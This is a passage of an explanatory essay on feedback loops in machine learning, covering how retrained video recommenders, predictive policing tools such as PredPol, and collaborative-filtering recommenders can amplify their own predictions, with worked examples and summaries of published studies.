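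This conclusion depends on b being the same for every video, which seems unlikely. A video with a striking thumbnail probably gains more from a place on the front page than a lecture does. Hardt finds that when b varies, each video settles at a·f*/(1 + δ − b), which need not be proportional to f*. If a is 1 and δ is 5, a video of quality 1 with a b of 1 settles at 1/5, or 0.2, while a video of quality 0.8 with a b of 3 settles at 0.8/3, or 0.267. The worse video therefore ranks first, even after further retraining.

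A larger penalty can correct the order. In this example, any δ above 10 puts the better video first, and at 20 the predictions are 0.05 and 0.044. But predictions that small add almost nothing to either video's watch time, so the penalty nearly eliminates the promotion, which is much closer to what Anagnostides and colleagues feared. The alternative is to calculate b and the stable signal separately for each video, using the two-retraining method. This works in the formula, but it needs many views of every video and no drift.

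Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, found a similar limit when they worked out how large the penalty should be. They studied linear regression in which each feature has its own feedback coefficient, always between −1 and 1. They judged the final model on data that no model had influenced, so that a model could not score well merely by making outcomes easier to predict. When the feedback is weak, the best penalty is proportional to the average coefficient. If every feature has the same coefficient, and the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, setting δ equal to b removes the error completely. (In Hardt's formula, the prediction then settles at a·f*/(1 + b − b), which is the stable signal itself.)

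When the coefficients differ, no single penalty suits all the features. If two features have coefficients of 0.2 and 0.6, the best penalty is about 0.4, and their weights settle at 0.83 and 1.25 times their correct values. The remaining error is roughly the variance of the coefficients. Self-negating feedback makes the weights too small, so the best penalty is negative, which enlarges them.

Hardt's other method for controlling strong feedback is normalization. After each retraining, the site rescales all its predictions to a fixed overall size, so that they can't grow and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose that the site has two videos, of quality 1 and 0.8, and starts by predicting 0 for the better one and 1 for the worse one. Let b be 3 for both, with the predictions rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. The better video catches up gradually and takes the lead at the sixth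 retraining. Hardt proves that this method works for any positive b that all the videos share, unless the starting predictions are exactly opposite to quality. The more the feedback outweighs the signal, the longer it takes.

Both methods assume that a slightly higher prediction brings slightly more promotion, but many displays don't work that way. Suppose the site gives its one top slot to the video with the highest prediction, and the slot adds three minutes to that video's watch time. If the worse video starts there, visitors watch it for 3.8 minutes and the better one for 1 minute, so the worse video stays on top however often the model is retrained. A penalty divides both predictions by the same number and normalization rescales them together, so neither changes which is higher. The better video would also have kept the slot if it had started there. This doesn't contradict Hardt's theorems,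 which assume a linear response, but a display ranking that makes up 90 per cent of a click seems closer to a top slot than to the linear formula.

The stable signal is the part of watch time that does not depend on the model. Hardt offers quality as one possible interpretation, but the signal may reflect something else. If visitors watch videos with misleading titles for longer wherever the site puts them, retraining will converge on a model that predicts longer watch times for those videos.

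### Randomizing over past models

With a top slot, watch times jump when two videos' predictions cross, and such a jump can leave retraining without any stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* avoids this problem by allowing the site to randomize. The site keeps all its past models and draws one at random for each prediction, instead of deploying the latest one. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

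The proof uses regret, which is the total loss of the models that the site deployed minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same records. For some ways of updating a model, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero over many rounds, whatever the data are. These include gradient descent, which takes a small step after each record, and, for strongly convex losses, retraining on all past records instead of only the latest. The guarantees hold even if an opponent sees the model before choosing each record to do as much damage as possible, so they also hold when viewers react to the model. The mixture of past models is therefore stable up to an error equal to the average regret, apart from sampling noise that averages out.

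This argument doesn't restrict the distribution map, so the response can be strong, discontinuous or both. It requires only that the loss be bounded and allow some method with low regret. Convexity is enough to guarantee such a method. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* constructs a non-convex loss for which no mixture is even close to stable, so the convexity assumption can't simply be dropped.

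In the earlier example, every outcome drops from 1 to 0 once the prediction reaches ½. Retraining on the latest data never settled there, but retraining on all the data so far predicts the average of past outcomes, which approaches ½. Starting from a prediction of 1, the next predictions are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Deploying exactly ½ every time would not be stable, because every outcome would then be 0. The mixture of these models is nearly stable because about half of them predict slightly below ½ and produce outcomes of 1.

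The video site can meet this guarantee with inaccurate predictions or a poor ranking. Suppose that the two videos again have a b of 3 and that the site allows no prediction above 10 minutes, which keeps the loss bounded. If the predictions start at 1 and the site retrains on all past records, both reach 10 by the third retraining and stay there. Visitors now watch for about 31 minutes, and 10 is the closest permitted prediction, so no permitted model would do better on these data. The result is stable, but the predictions are far too low and the two videos are tied. In the top-slot example, the site that always shows the worse video first is also stable, because it predicts both watch times perfectly. Hardt can draw a conclusion about the ranking by assuming a particular response. Without any assumption about the response, one can show only that the site has no reason to change its model,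 given the data it collects.

The number of deployments is a practical obstacle. With gradient descent on a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, halving the error takes about four times as many deployed models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* points out that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Its method uses each deployment to measure the slope of the loss, which rules out a large part of the remaining range of parameters. Once the range is small enough, the method calculates how much weight each deployed model should get in the mixture. The number of deployments grows with the number of parameters times the logarithm of one over the error. Ignoring constant factors, ten parameters and an error of a thousandth require about 70 deployments instead of a million,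 but each deployment has to supply about a million records.

If the feedback is weak enough to meet the lender's condition, the site can use a single model instead of randomizing. Averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture, weighted by their probabilities, gives a model that is stable to the same accuracy.

### Audiences with memory

So far, the data have depended only on the model now in use. But people who subscribed because of a video the site promoted last month may still be subscribed this month. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) replaced the distribution map with a transition map, which determines the new data from the previous data and the current model. They define ε so that a unit of difference in either the previous data or the model changes the new data by at most ε.

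Retraining is guaranteed to converge if ε(1 + L/γ) is below 1 with memory, or if εL/γ is below 1 without it. When L equals γ, memory lowers the limit on ε from 1 to ½. Brown and colleagues give an example that shows why. Let the watch time be 1, plus ε times the previous watch time, plus ε times the prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous watch time, so the two effects add up, and each change in watch time is 2ε times the one before. If ε is 0.6, watch times that start at 1 rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. Without the memory term, they would settle at 2.5.

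A short experiment would miss the runaway feedback in this example. Raising the prediction by one minute adds 0.6 minutes to the watch time in the next round, so an experiment that stopped there would find an effect that looks safely below 1. If the site keeps the higher prediction in place, however, the effect carries over from round to round and builds up to 0.6/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5 minutes.

A site could also wait for its audience to settle before it retrains. Brown and colleagues prove that this delayed retraining also converges, though their bound on the number of rounds is larger than for immediate retraining. Waiting doesn't help in the example with ε at 0.6, because the site would then retrain on the full effect of 1.5.

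They compared the two approaches in the lender's credit simulation, with three groups of applicants. One group responded to the current model, another to the model from one round earlier, and the third to the one from two rounds earlier. At moderate values of ε, retraining every third round needed fewer retrainings to converge but more rounds in total. At ε = 25, the quickest group received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, although all three groups started with identical records. Retraining every third round reduced this gap only to 2.09 per cent.

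Brown and colleagues acknowledge their theory's main weakness, which is that an institution has no clear way to check whether its environment follows a fixed transition map, let alone measure the map's sensitivity. They suggest reading their theorems as conditional statements that ordinary retraining is sensible if the world is not too sensitive to the model or to the past.

The regret argument also applies when the audience has memory, without any such condition. Whatever the audience remembers, a low-regret method produces a sequence of models that no single fixed model would have beaten on the same data. But this comparison holds the data fixed, and a different model might have built up a different audience over the years.

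### Viewers whom the site does not steer

Some of a site's visitors arrive through links from friends or search engines, and the site's predictions have no effect on what they watch. *Partially Performative Prediction* describes such a mixture. In each round, a share α of the data comes from an outside source that does not depend on the model, and the rest responds to the model as before. Both the outside source and α can change from round to round.

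As in the lender's case, an outside share of α multiplies the ratio εL/γ by 1 − α. In Hardt's example with b at 3, retraining would converge without any penalty if more than two thirds of the views came from outside and the outside viewers' habits stayed the same. If their habits change, the stable model changes too, and retraining has to follow it. The paper therefore measures success by the total extra loss compared with each round's stable model. If the reduced ratio stays below 1 and the loss meets the usual conditions, this total is at most a constant times the sum of the first model's distance from the first stable model and the distance the stable model travels afterwards.

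A simulation with credit records shows both effects. One group could change some of its features in response to the model, and an outside group ignored the model. When the outside group's average features stayed fixed, retraining did better the larger that group's share was. When those averages jumped at random in every round, retraining instead did better the faster the outside share shrank. Both the strategic response and the drift came from simple formulas, so the simulation confirms the theory but doesn't show which case is more common.

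Feedback also makes outside changes harder to follow. The bound on how far the stable model can move grows as the weakened ratio approaches 1. For example, in Hardt's formula without a penalty, the stable prediction is a·f*/(1 − b). If b is 0.9, a one-minute change in the stable signal therefore moves the stable prediction by ten minutes, and each round of retraining closes only a tenth of the remaining gap. A penalty of 5 reduces the movement to about 0.2 minutes and closes 85 per cent of the gap in each round, but the predictions are then again only a sixth of the true watch time.

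## Police patrols sent where past patrols found crime

A police force cannot patrol every street, whereas a video site can make sure that every video gets some views. Officers record no crime on streets where they aren't sent, so a model trained on their records predicts little crime there, which gives the force a reason to stay away. This loop works through selective observation and can occur even if the amount of crime never changes.

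Most of the research concerns PredPol, a program that American police forces began using in the early 2010s. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and flags the ones where it predicts the most crime during the next shift. Officers patrol those boxes when they aren't answering calls.

### PredPol's aftershock model

PredPol's formula comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes further ones more likely nearby for a while, and burglaries seem to do the same, because burglars often return to streets where they have succeeded. The predicted rate of crime in a box is

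background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of kωe^(−ωs),

where s is the number of days since each crime. The background rate is a constant that belongs to the box. The number k is how many further crimes each crime sets off on average, and ω controls how quickly the effect fades. If k is 0.3 and ω is 0.1, a burglary at first adds 0.03 crimes a day to the prediction. After a week it adds half as much, and over time it adds 0.3 crimes in all. To fit the formula, the software alternates between two steps. It estimates how likely each past crime is to be an aftershock of an earlier one, and then it uses those estimates to update the background rates, k and ω.

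The formula uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and PredPol's founders have called it race-neutral for that reason. But it includes a crime only if somebody recorded it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that PredPol therefore predicts where incidents will be recorded, which may not be where crime happens.

Crime data includes reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, and discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol. The model's predictions influence where officers patrol, and so where they discover incidents. Residents' reports depend much less on patrols. People usually report a stolen car whether or not an officer was nearby, but they rarely report buying drugs. The risk of a feedback loop therefore depends largely on how much of the data comes from discovered incidents.

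### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Lum later explained in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), that they chose drug crime because public health surveys ask people about drug use, which provides an estimate that doesn't depend on the police. Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population that matched the demographics of each part of Oakland, and used a 2011 national survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square.

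The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. One was in West Oakland and the other was along International Boulevard.

Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm make a prediction for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged squares that were already over-represented in the police records. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. Up to this point, the algorithm had reproduced the pattern in the records without any feedback.

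In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added the feedback. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they increased the crimes observed there that day by 20 per cent, assuming that officers find more crime where they spend more time. They fed the enlarged records back into the algorithm, and the gap between its predicted rates for targeted and other squares grew wider than it had with the original records.

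The 20 per cent increase was assumed rather than measured. Because it is a fixed proportion, a square that the algorithm flagged every day would have about a fifth too many incidents, and the excess would probably stop growing there. This is good evidence that patrols can become more likely to return to the same places, but weaker evidence that the excess would keep growing.

Some critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live, so the survey estimates could give the wrong locations for drug crime. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. Lum added that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates were wrong, since it depends only on officers finding extra crime where the algorithm sends them.

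### An urn for two neighbourhoods

Ensign and colleagues studied the long-run behaviour of such a loop using a model simple enough to solve exactly. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. Crimes in the other neighbourhood go unrecorded that day.

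This model is generous to the police because it assumes that the officer discovers crime at its true rate in both places, without prejudice or extra zeal.

Suppose first that the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates. If A has 70 per cent of the balls, it gets 70 per cent of the patrols and so, on average, 70 per cent of the new records. The same is true of any other share. In the terms of Hardt's formula for the video site, b is 1 and the stable signal is zero, so every allocation is stable and patrols have no tendency to move towards an equal split.

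The long-run share depends on luck in the early draws. For this kind of urn, it is known to follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that can be bell-like, flat or lopsided depending on how many red and black balls the urn holds at the start. With one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the long-run share of red will be close to 62 per cent, give or take a point or two, because chance draws barely change the proportions among so many old records. A police force that starts with few records may therefore end up with any split of patrols between the two neighbourhoods, while one that starts with many will keep whatever bias those records contain. An officer who chose between the neighbourhoods by tossing a fair coin would find that they had the same crime rate.

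Now suppose the chance of finding a crime on a visit is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. If the officer divides 1,000 days equally, A produces 50 new records and B produces 55, so B gets 52.4 per cent of the new records and its share of the urn rises. If the officer spent 600 of the next 1,000 days in B, B would get 62.3 per cent. B's share of the new records is always larger than its share of the patrols, so its share of the patrols keeps rising and approaches 100 per cent. Dividing patrols in proportion to the crime rates would have sent 52.4 per cent of them to B.

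The urn can take extremely long to approach this limit. A's count grows roughly as B's count raised to the power 10/11, so if both neighbourhoods start with the same large number of records, B's count has to grow about 31-billion-fold before B gets 90 per cent of the patrols. When crime rates are this close, the starting records matter far more to a real police force than the eventual runaway does.

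The feedback runs away faster when the rates are further apart, or when the model discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated this discarding by giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day. They took their inputs from Lum and Isaac's Oakland data.

| Area | Past incidents (balls at the start) | Estimated drug incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most recorded incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
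| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The randomly chosen area had almost two thirds as much estimated drug crime as the top area, but only about 1 per cent as many recorded incidents.

Ensign and colleagues ran the urn 1,000 times, each for 1,000 days, first with the top two areas and then with the top area and the random one. Both times, the simulations converged on sending every patrol to the top area, although its true share of the drug crime was 56.7 per cent against the second area and 61.0 per cent against the random one. They report similar results without forgetting, but the process must then be much slower. Based on the average number of balls added each day, the top area would still have only about 70 per cent of the patrols against the second area after 1,000 days.

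### Adding residents' reports

Police records normally include reported incidents too, and these arrive from both neighbourhoods every day, wherever the officer went. Let w be the weight that the model gives to reported incidents and 1 − w the weight it gives to discovered ones. If x is A's share of the patrols, the records grow each day by an average of

λ_A(w + (1 − w)x) for A, and λ_B(w + (1 − w)(1 − x)) for B,

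where λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates. The share stops changing when A's part of the new records equals x, which gives a quadratic equation. For Oakland's top two areas and equal weights, it is

0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0,

and its positive solution is 0.599. The top area therefore gets 59.9 per cent of the patrols, where 56.7 per cent would be right. The loop causes an error of about three percentage points and then settles. Against the random area, the top area gets 65.9 per cent, about five points too many.

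Other weights give the following long-run shares, without forgetting.

| Weight on reported incidents | Oakland's top area against the second | Busier area, with rates of 11% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 97% | 91% |
| 10% | 78% | 62% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |
| 100% (true share) | 57% | 52% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly conclude that reported incidents reduce the feedback but can't remove it. The reduction is large, though. Even a 10 per cent weight on residents' reports prevents a complete runaway, just as viewers who arrive from outside links weaken the loop on a video site. The calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, and that seeing more patrol cars doesn't change how often they report it.

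### Discarding records to repair the loop

If an officer spends 90 per cent of days in A, 90 per cent of the discovered incidents will come from A even when the two crime rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often police were sent to the place. When the officer finds a crime, their method draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new record only if that ball has the other colour.

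If both areas have a crime rate of 10 per cent and A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, the officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The second draw keeps a tenth of those from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. In general, A gains new balls at the rate xλ_A(1 − x) and B at the rate (1 − x)λ_Bx. Both rates share the factor x(1 − x), so the new records arrive in the ratio of the crime rates. In the Oakland simulations, the repaired urn appeared to converge on the correct shares of 56.7 and 61.0 per cent.

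The repair is closely related to a method that the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952 for surveys in which some people are more likely to be sampled than others. Their method, called inverse-probability weighting, keeps every record but counts each one as 1 divided by its probability of being observed. In the example, the 90 crimes from A count as 90/0.9 = 100, and the 10 from B count as 10/0.1 = 100. The total is right on average because a crime with a 10 per cent chance of being recorded is missing nine times out of ten and counts as ten crimes the other time. Recommender systems can use the same weighting to correct for which items they displayed.

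Both methods become less reliable as patrols become more uneven. Discarding incidents leaves only 18 of the 100 in the example, and would leave about 2 in 100 if A got 99 per cent of the patrols. Weighting keeps every incident, but if an area gets 1 per cent of the patrols, each crime found there counts as 100, so one chance discovery can distort the estimate. If an area gets no patrols, neither method can recover any information about crime there.

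The urn always leaves some chance of visiting either neighbourhood, but PredPol flags only a fixed number of boxes, those with the highest predictions. A box just below the cut-off has no chance of being patrolled on the model's advice, though officers may pass through it for other reasons. To use the repair, a police force would have to choose some patrol locations at random and record the probability of choosing each one.

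Ensign and colleagues tested the repair on PredPol, with simulated crime in the same areas of Oakland. Each day, the software trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a rate for each of two areas. A random draw then sent the patrol to one of them, with probabilities proportional to the predicted rates. The repair only filtered the input records, so it needed no access to the software's internal workings. Over 300 simulated runs of a year each, the ordinary version fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right allocation. The repaired version fluctuated around the right allocation, but was still quite noisy. Ensign and colleagues also report that PredPol remained susceptible to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported incidents, a worse result than one would expect from the urn's quadratic.

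The repair corrects for how often police visit a place, but not for what they do there. If officers search people more aggressively in A, they will discover a larger fraction of its crime, and the repaired model will learn this inflated discovery rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting is skewed by area and by type of crime, and that their solution might not work when discovered and reported incidents no longer reflect the true crime rates.

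### Patrols that change the crime rate

Crime rates in the urn are constant, so it leaves out deterrence, the usual reason for sending patrols. If patrols deter crime, the feedback also changes outcomes and becomes self-negating. Police go where the model predicts burglary, fewer burglaries happen there, the prediction falls, and the patrols move elsewhere.

Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) measured this effect in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police there added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes the software used to generate its boxes. The software kept generating boxes from the old list of crimes but did not send them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with boxes that were chosen in the same way but not sent to them, controlling for past crime in each box.

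Serious property and violent crime was about 30 per cent lower in the boxes officers had received, and it did not appear to move to neighbouring boxes. The 30 per cent estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size. Calls about gunfire rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per thousand boxes each shift, compared with an average of about 0.5. There was weaker evidence of an increase in traffic incidents, which police rarely record unless an officer sees them.

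Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. For burglary and robbery, deterrence seems to outweigh extra discovery, so a model trained on those records should tend to send patrols away from places they have recently covered. For gunfire calls and traffic offences, patrols add records, so a model trained on those could send officers back. This jurisdiction used gunfire calls as an input but not traffic incidents.

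These results also make the repair harder. A model trained only on data from patrolled places learns how much crime happens there while police are present. If patrols prevent a third of burglaries, even perfectly weighted records will underestimate how many would happen without patrols. Some of the rise in gunfire calls may also come from residents who decided to report gunfire because they saw an officer nearby, in which case reported incidents are part of the feedback loop too.

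### The vendors' defence and the Los Angeles trial

PredPol's makers objected that Lum and Isaac had used data the company doesn't use. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company's explanation that it avoids predicting drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) reports that PredPol also says it excludes traffic citations and arrests, and that the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, say they rely on victims' reports of property and violent crime. This is a strong defence in the urn model, which has no feedback if all the data come from residents and their reports match the true rates.

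Lum answered that the Oakland data, much like PredPol's own inputs, contained crime reports as well as arrests, and that the argument applied to any police records that cover some places better than others. This is a fair point about bias, but it doesn't show that there is a feedback loop in burglary records.

The vendors' best evidence comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from PredPol's algorithm or a police crime analyst, and the officers weren't told which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compares arrests on days when the algorithm chose the boxes with arrests on days when the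 analyst did. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in the divisions were unchanged or slightly lower on the algorithm's days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. They attribute this increase to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, since arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 per cent in the third.

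The trial is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not make arrests more biased in the short run. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show whether arrests were biased under both systems. It also could not have detected a slowly growing feedback loop, because the map was chosen at random each day and days with either map added to the same crime records. Any distortion that built up in those records would have been available to both the algorithm and the analysts.

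The doubling of arrests inside the boxes also explains why the choice of training data matters so much. If PredPol had trained on arrests, its boxes would have supplied twice as many as the analysts' boxes did. Other patrols generate very few arrests. Akpinar and colleagues cite a Pittsburgh trial in which 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots led to only 4 arrests.

The analysts' maps may also create a feedback loop, because they too are based on past records. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot mapping in a simulation of Baltimore. They placed either 40 or 400 simulated officers each day for 300 days. Each officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood. In half of the eight settings, residents also reported 40 per cent of crimes.

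Both methods concentrated police in fewer places over time. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings, and it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' shares of police in five. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might have reversed the comparison. In some settings the extra police went to White neighbourhoods. A loop amplifies whatever imbalance it starts from, so the neighbourhoods that receive extra police can differ from one city to another.

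### Uneven reporting by victims

Training only on victims' reports removes most of the feedback in the urn, but it leaves the assumption that victims in different places are equally likely to report. Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't. They used a survey in which about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, said whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had told the police. The proportion of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13 per cent in one district to 33 per cent in others.

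They simulated six years of crime with an aftershock model, matched the amount in each district to the survey, and deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They then trained a PredPol-like model on the remaining crimes, and it chose 50 hot spots a day, each a square kilometre. Because this model had the same form as the one that generated the crimes, any errors came mainly from the missing reports.

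Usaquén had the city's highest victimization rate, at 18 per cent, and its lowest reporting rate. The model gave it only 20 per cent of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported, got 126 per cent. On average, a square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. A simple moving average of past crime counts produced similar errors.

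An obvious correction is to divide each district's predictions by its reporting rate, which is inverse-probability weighting again. This gave most districts about the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. A district's average reporting rate doesn't show which of its squares lost the most reports by chance, and the division enlarges that random error along with the rest of the prediction. Correcting individual squares would require a representative survey in each of hundreds of small areas. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) instead tries to account for the missing crimes while fitting the aftershock model, again using Bogotá's reporting rates.

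Akpinar and colleagues' simulation does not include patrols, so the bias they found is not a feedback loop. It stays the same size from day to day unless patrols change how willing people are to report. But a permanent shortage of police may be no better for the residents of Usaquén than a growing one. The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. Some American studies that Akpinar and colleagues review found the highest reporting rates for assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, so relying on victims' reports could send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods in one city and too few in another.

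### What happened in real deployments

No one appears to have measured a runaway loop in a real police force. Lum and Isaac used predictions that no police force had received, and the urn results come from mathematics and simulation. The Los Angeles trial was not designed to find a loop. Jabri measured one step of the loop, how patrols affected crime and calls in real boxes, but did not follow the predictions from one retraining to the next.

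The news organization The Markup investigated PredPol's real predictions. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that the investigation found PredPol often forecast many times more crime for other neighbourhoods than for mostly white ones. A feedback loop, uneven reporting or real differences in crime could each produce such a large disparity. A report on the investigation, copied in the AI Incident Database, notes that independent studies are scarce because vendors have not released their raw data.

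Several police forces gave up the software for more ordinary reasons. Motherboard's *Minority Retort: Why Oakland Police Turned Down Predictive Policing* reports that Oakland decided against it and that two nearby cities, Richmond and Milpitas, ended their contracts with PredPol. Officials in the area doubted that knowing where crime would happen helped prevent it. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol later renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023.

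The practice has outlasted the company. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* lists hot-spot mapping among current police uses of AI and gives a knife-crime model at West Midlands Police as its British example. *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a campaign by the British civil liberties group Liberty, calls for binding rules on which data police may feed into such systems. In the United States, *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes police use of AI as growing faster than the rules for it.

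Since February 2025, the European Union has prohibited systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The prohibition generally does not cover predictions about places, such as PredPol's. Amnesty International wants to go further and ban AI risk profiling, Computer Weekly reported in June 2026 in *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*.

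## Recommender systems trained on the clicks they cause

A recommender system chooses which videos, songs, articles or products to show each user of a site. It learns from what users click, but users can click only on what it shows them, so it learns little about items it never displays. Recommendations can also affect what users click because a prominent position attracts clicks by itself, and months of exposure may change what a user likes.

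### What a click records

If a site shows a thriller more often than a documentary, it will record more clicks on the thriller even if people like the two equally. Dividing the clicks by the number of displays corrects for this, but the resulting rate still overstates the thriller's appeal to users in general, because the site showed it to people whose earlier clicks suggested that they like thrillers. If 10 per cent of them click, perhaps only 2 per cent of everyone else would have. Statisticians call such data confounded because users' tastes influence both what the site shows them and what they click, which makes it hard to tell how many clicks come from taste and how many from the display. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) examines what happens when a site ignores this problem and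 keeps retraining.

Confounded clicks also distort comparisons between recommenders. Developers usually test how well each one predicts clicks held out of training. If an older recommender influenced those clicks, a new one that resembles it will score well whether or not users would prefer it. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a research site that recommends films by collaborative filtering, which means finding patterns in many users' choices. Researchers often test new recommenders on its public data, where other collaborative filters probably have an advantage.

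### A simulated community of 100 users

In a simulation, the researcher sets the users' true tastes and can check whether their behaviour still matches those tastes. Chaney and colleagues gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes and added ten new items in every round. Each user chose one item per round, without repeats, based on how much they expected to like it and its place in the recommended list. An item counted for 57 per cent of its expected value in second place and 16 per cent in tenth. A user would therefore choose the tenth item over the first only if they expected to like it more than six times as much.

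The simulation compared four realistic recommenders with two baselines. The first ranked items by overall popularity, the second matched items' attributes to each user's profile (content filtering), and the third relied on the choices of a user's social contacts. The fourth used matrix factorization, a kind of collaborative filtering that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers learned from past choices. The baselines were a recommender that listed items in random order and an ideal one that ranked them by their true value to the user.

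Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two users who have each chosen 50 items, with 25 in common, score 25/75, or a third. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers subtracted the score the same users had under the ideal recommender.

When the recommenders trained only once, after 50 rounds, users became slightly more alike than their tastes warranted, then returned to the ideal level over the next 50 rounds. When the recommenders retrained every round from the 10th to the 100th, all except the random one made users too alike. This excess similarity kept growing without a corresponding increase in the value users got from their choices. Among users paired at random, the popularity ranking had the strongest effect and content filtering the weakest.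 Chaney and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

Under every recommender, the users who got the least value compared with the ideal were generally those who had become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a model that represents each user with a few numbers fits unusual tastes badly, so it may push people with those tastes towards choices that suit someone else.

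Comparing training once with training repeatedly does not isolate the effect of retraining. A recommender trained once could recommend only items that existed when it was trained, while its users could also choose newer ones. That alone would probably have made its influence fade.

### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

The users in that simulation have fixed tastes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies users whose tastes change, and separates two effects that people often confuse. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what the system shows, while an echo chamber is a change in the user's interests caused by repeated exposure. A site that shows someone only cookery videos has put them in a filter bubble even if they like cookery as much as before.

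Jiang and colleagues represent a user's interest in an item by a number, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it. To study the echo chamber alone, they ask what happens when the system keeps showing the same item forever. In the simplest version, each exposure turns an interest of v into

(1 + k)v + c,

where k and c are constants. If c is zero and k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten exposures and to 117 after fifty. If k is −0.1, it shrinks to 0.35 after ten and then fades away. As in the watch-time model of the video site, the outcome depends on whether the multiplier is larger or smaller than 1.

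People don't react the same way every time, so the general version adds chance. Jiang and colleagues call an interest weakly degenerate if it eventually passes every limit, even if it later comes back. Their main condition for this is that the interest always has some chance of rising when it is at or above a certain threshold, and some chance of falling when it is at or below that threshold. From any point in a limited range, a long enough run of outward steps would take the interest out of the range. Such a run always has at least some minimum chance of happening, so over unlimited time it is certain to happen.

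This condition is so mild that we learn little about recommenders from it. Suppose an interest falls halfway back to zero after every exposure, but random shocks from a bell curve also move it. The interest still meets the condition, because a shock of any size will eventually occur.

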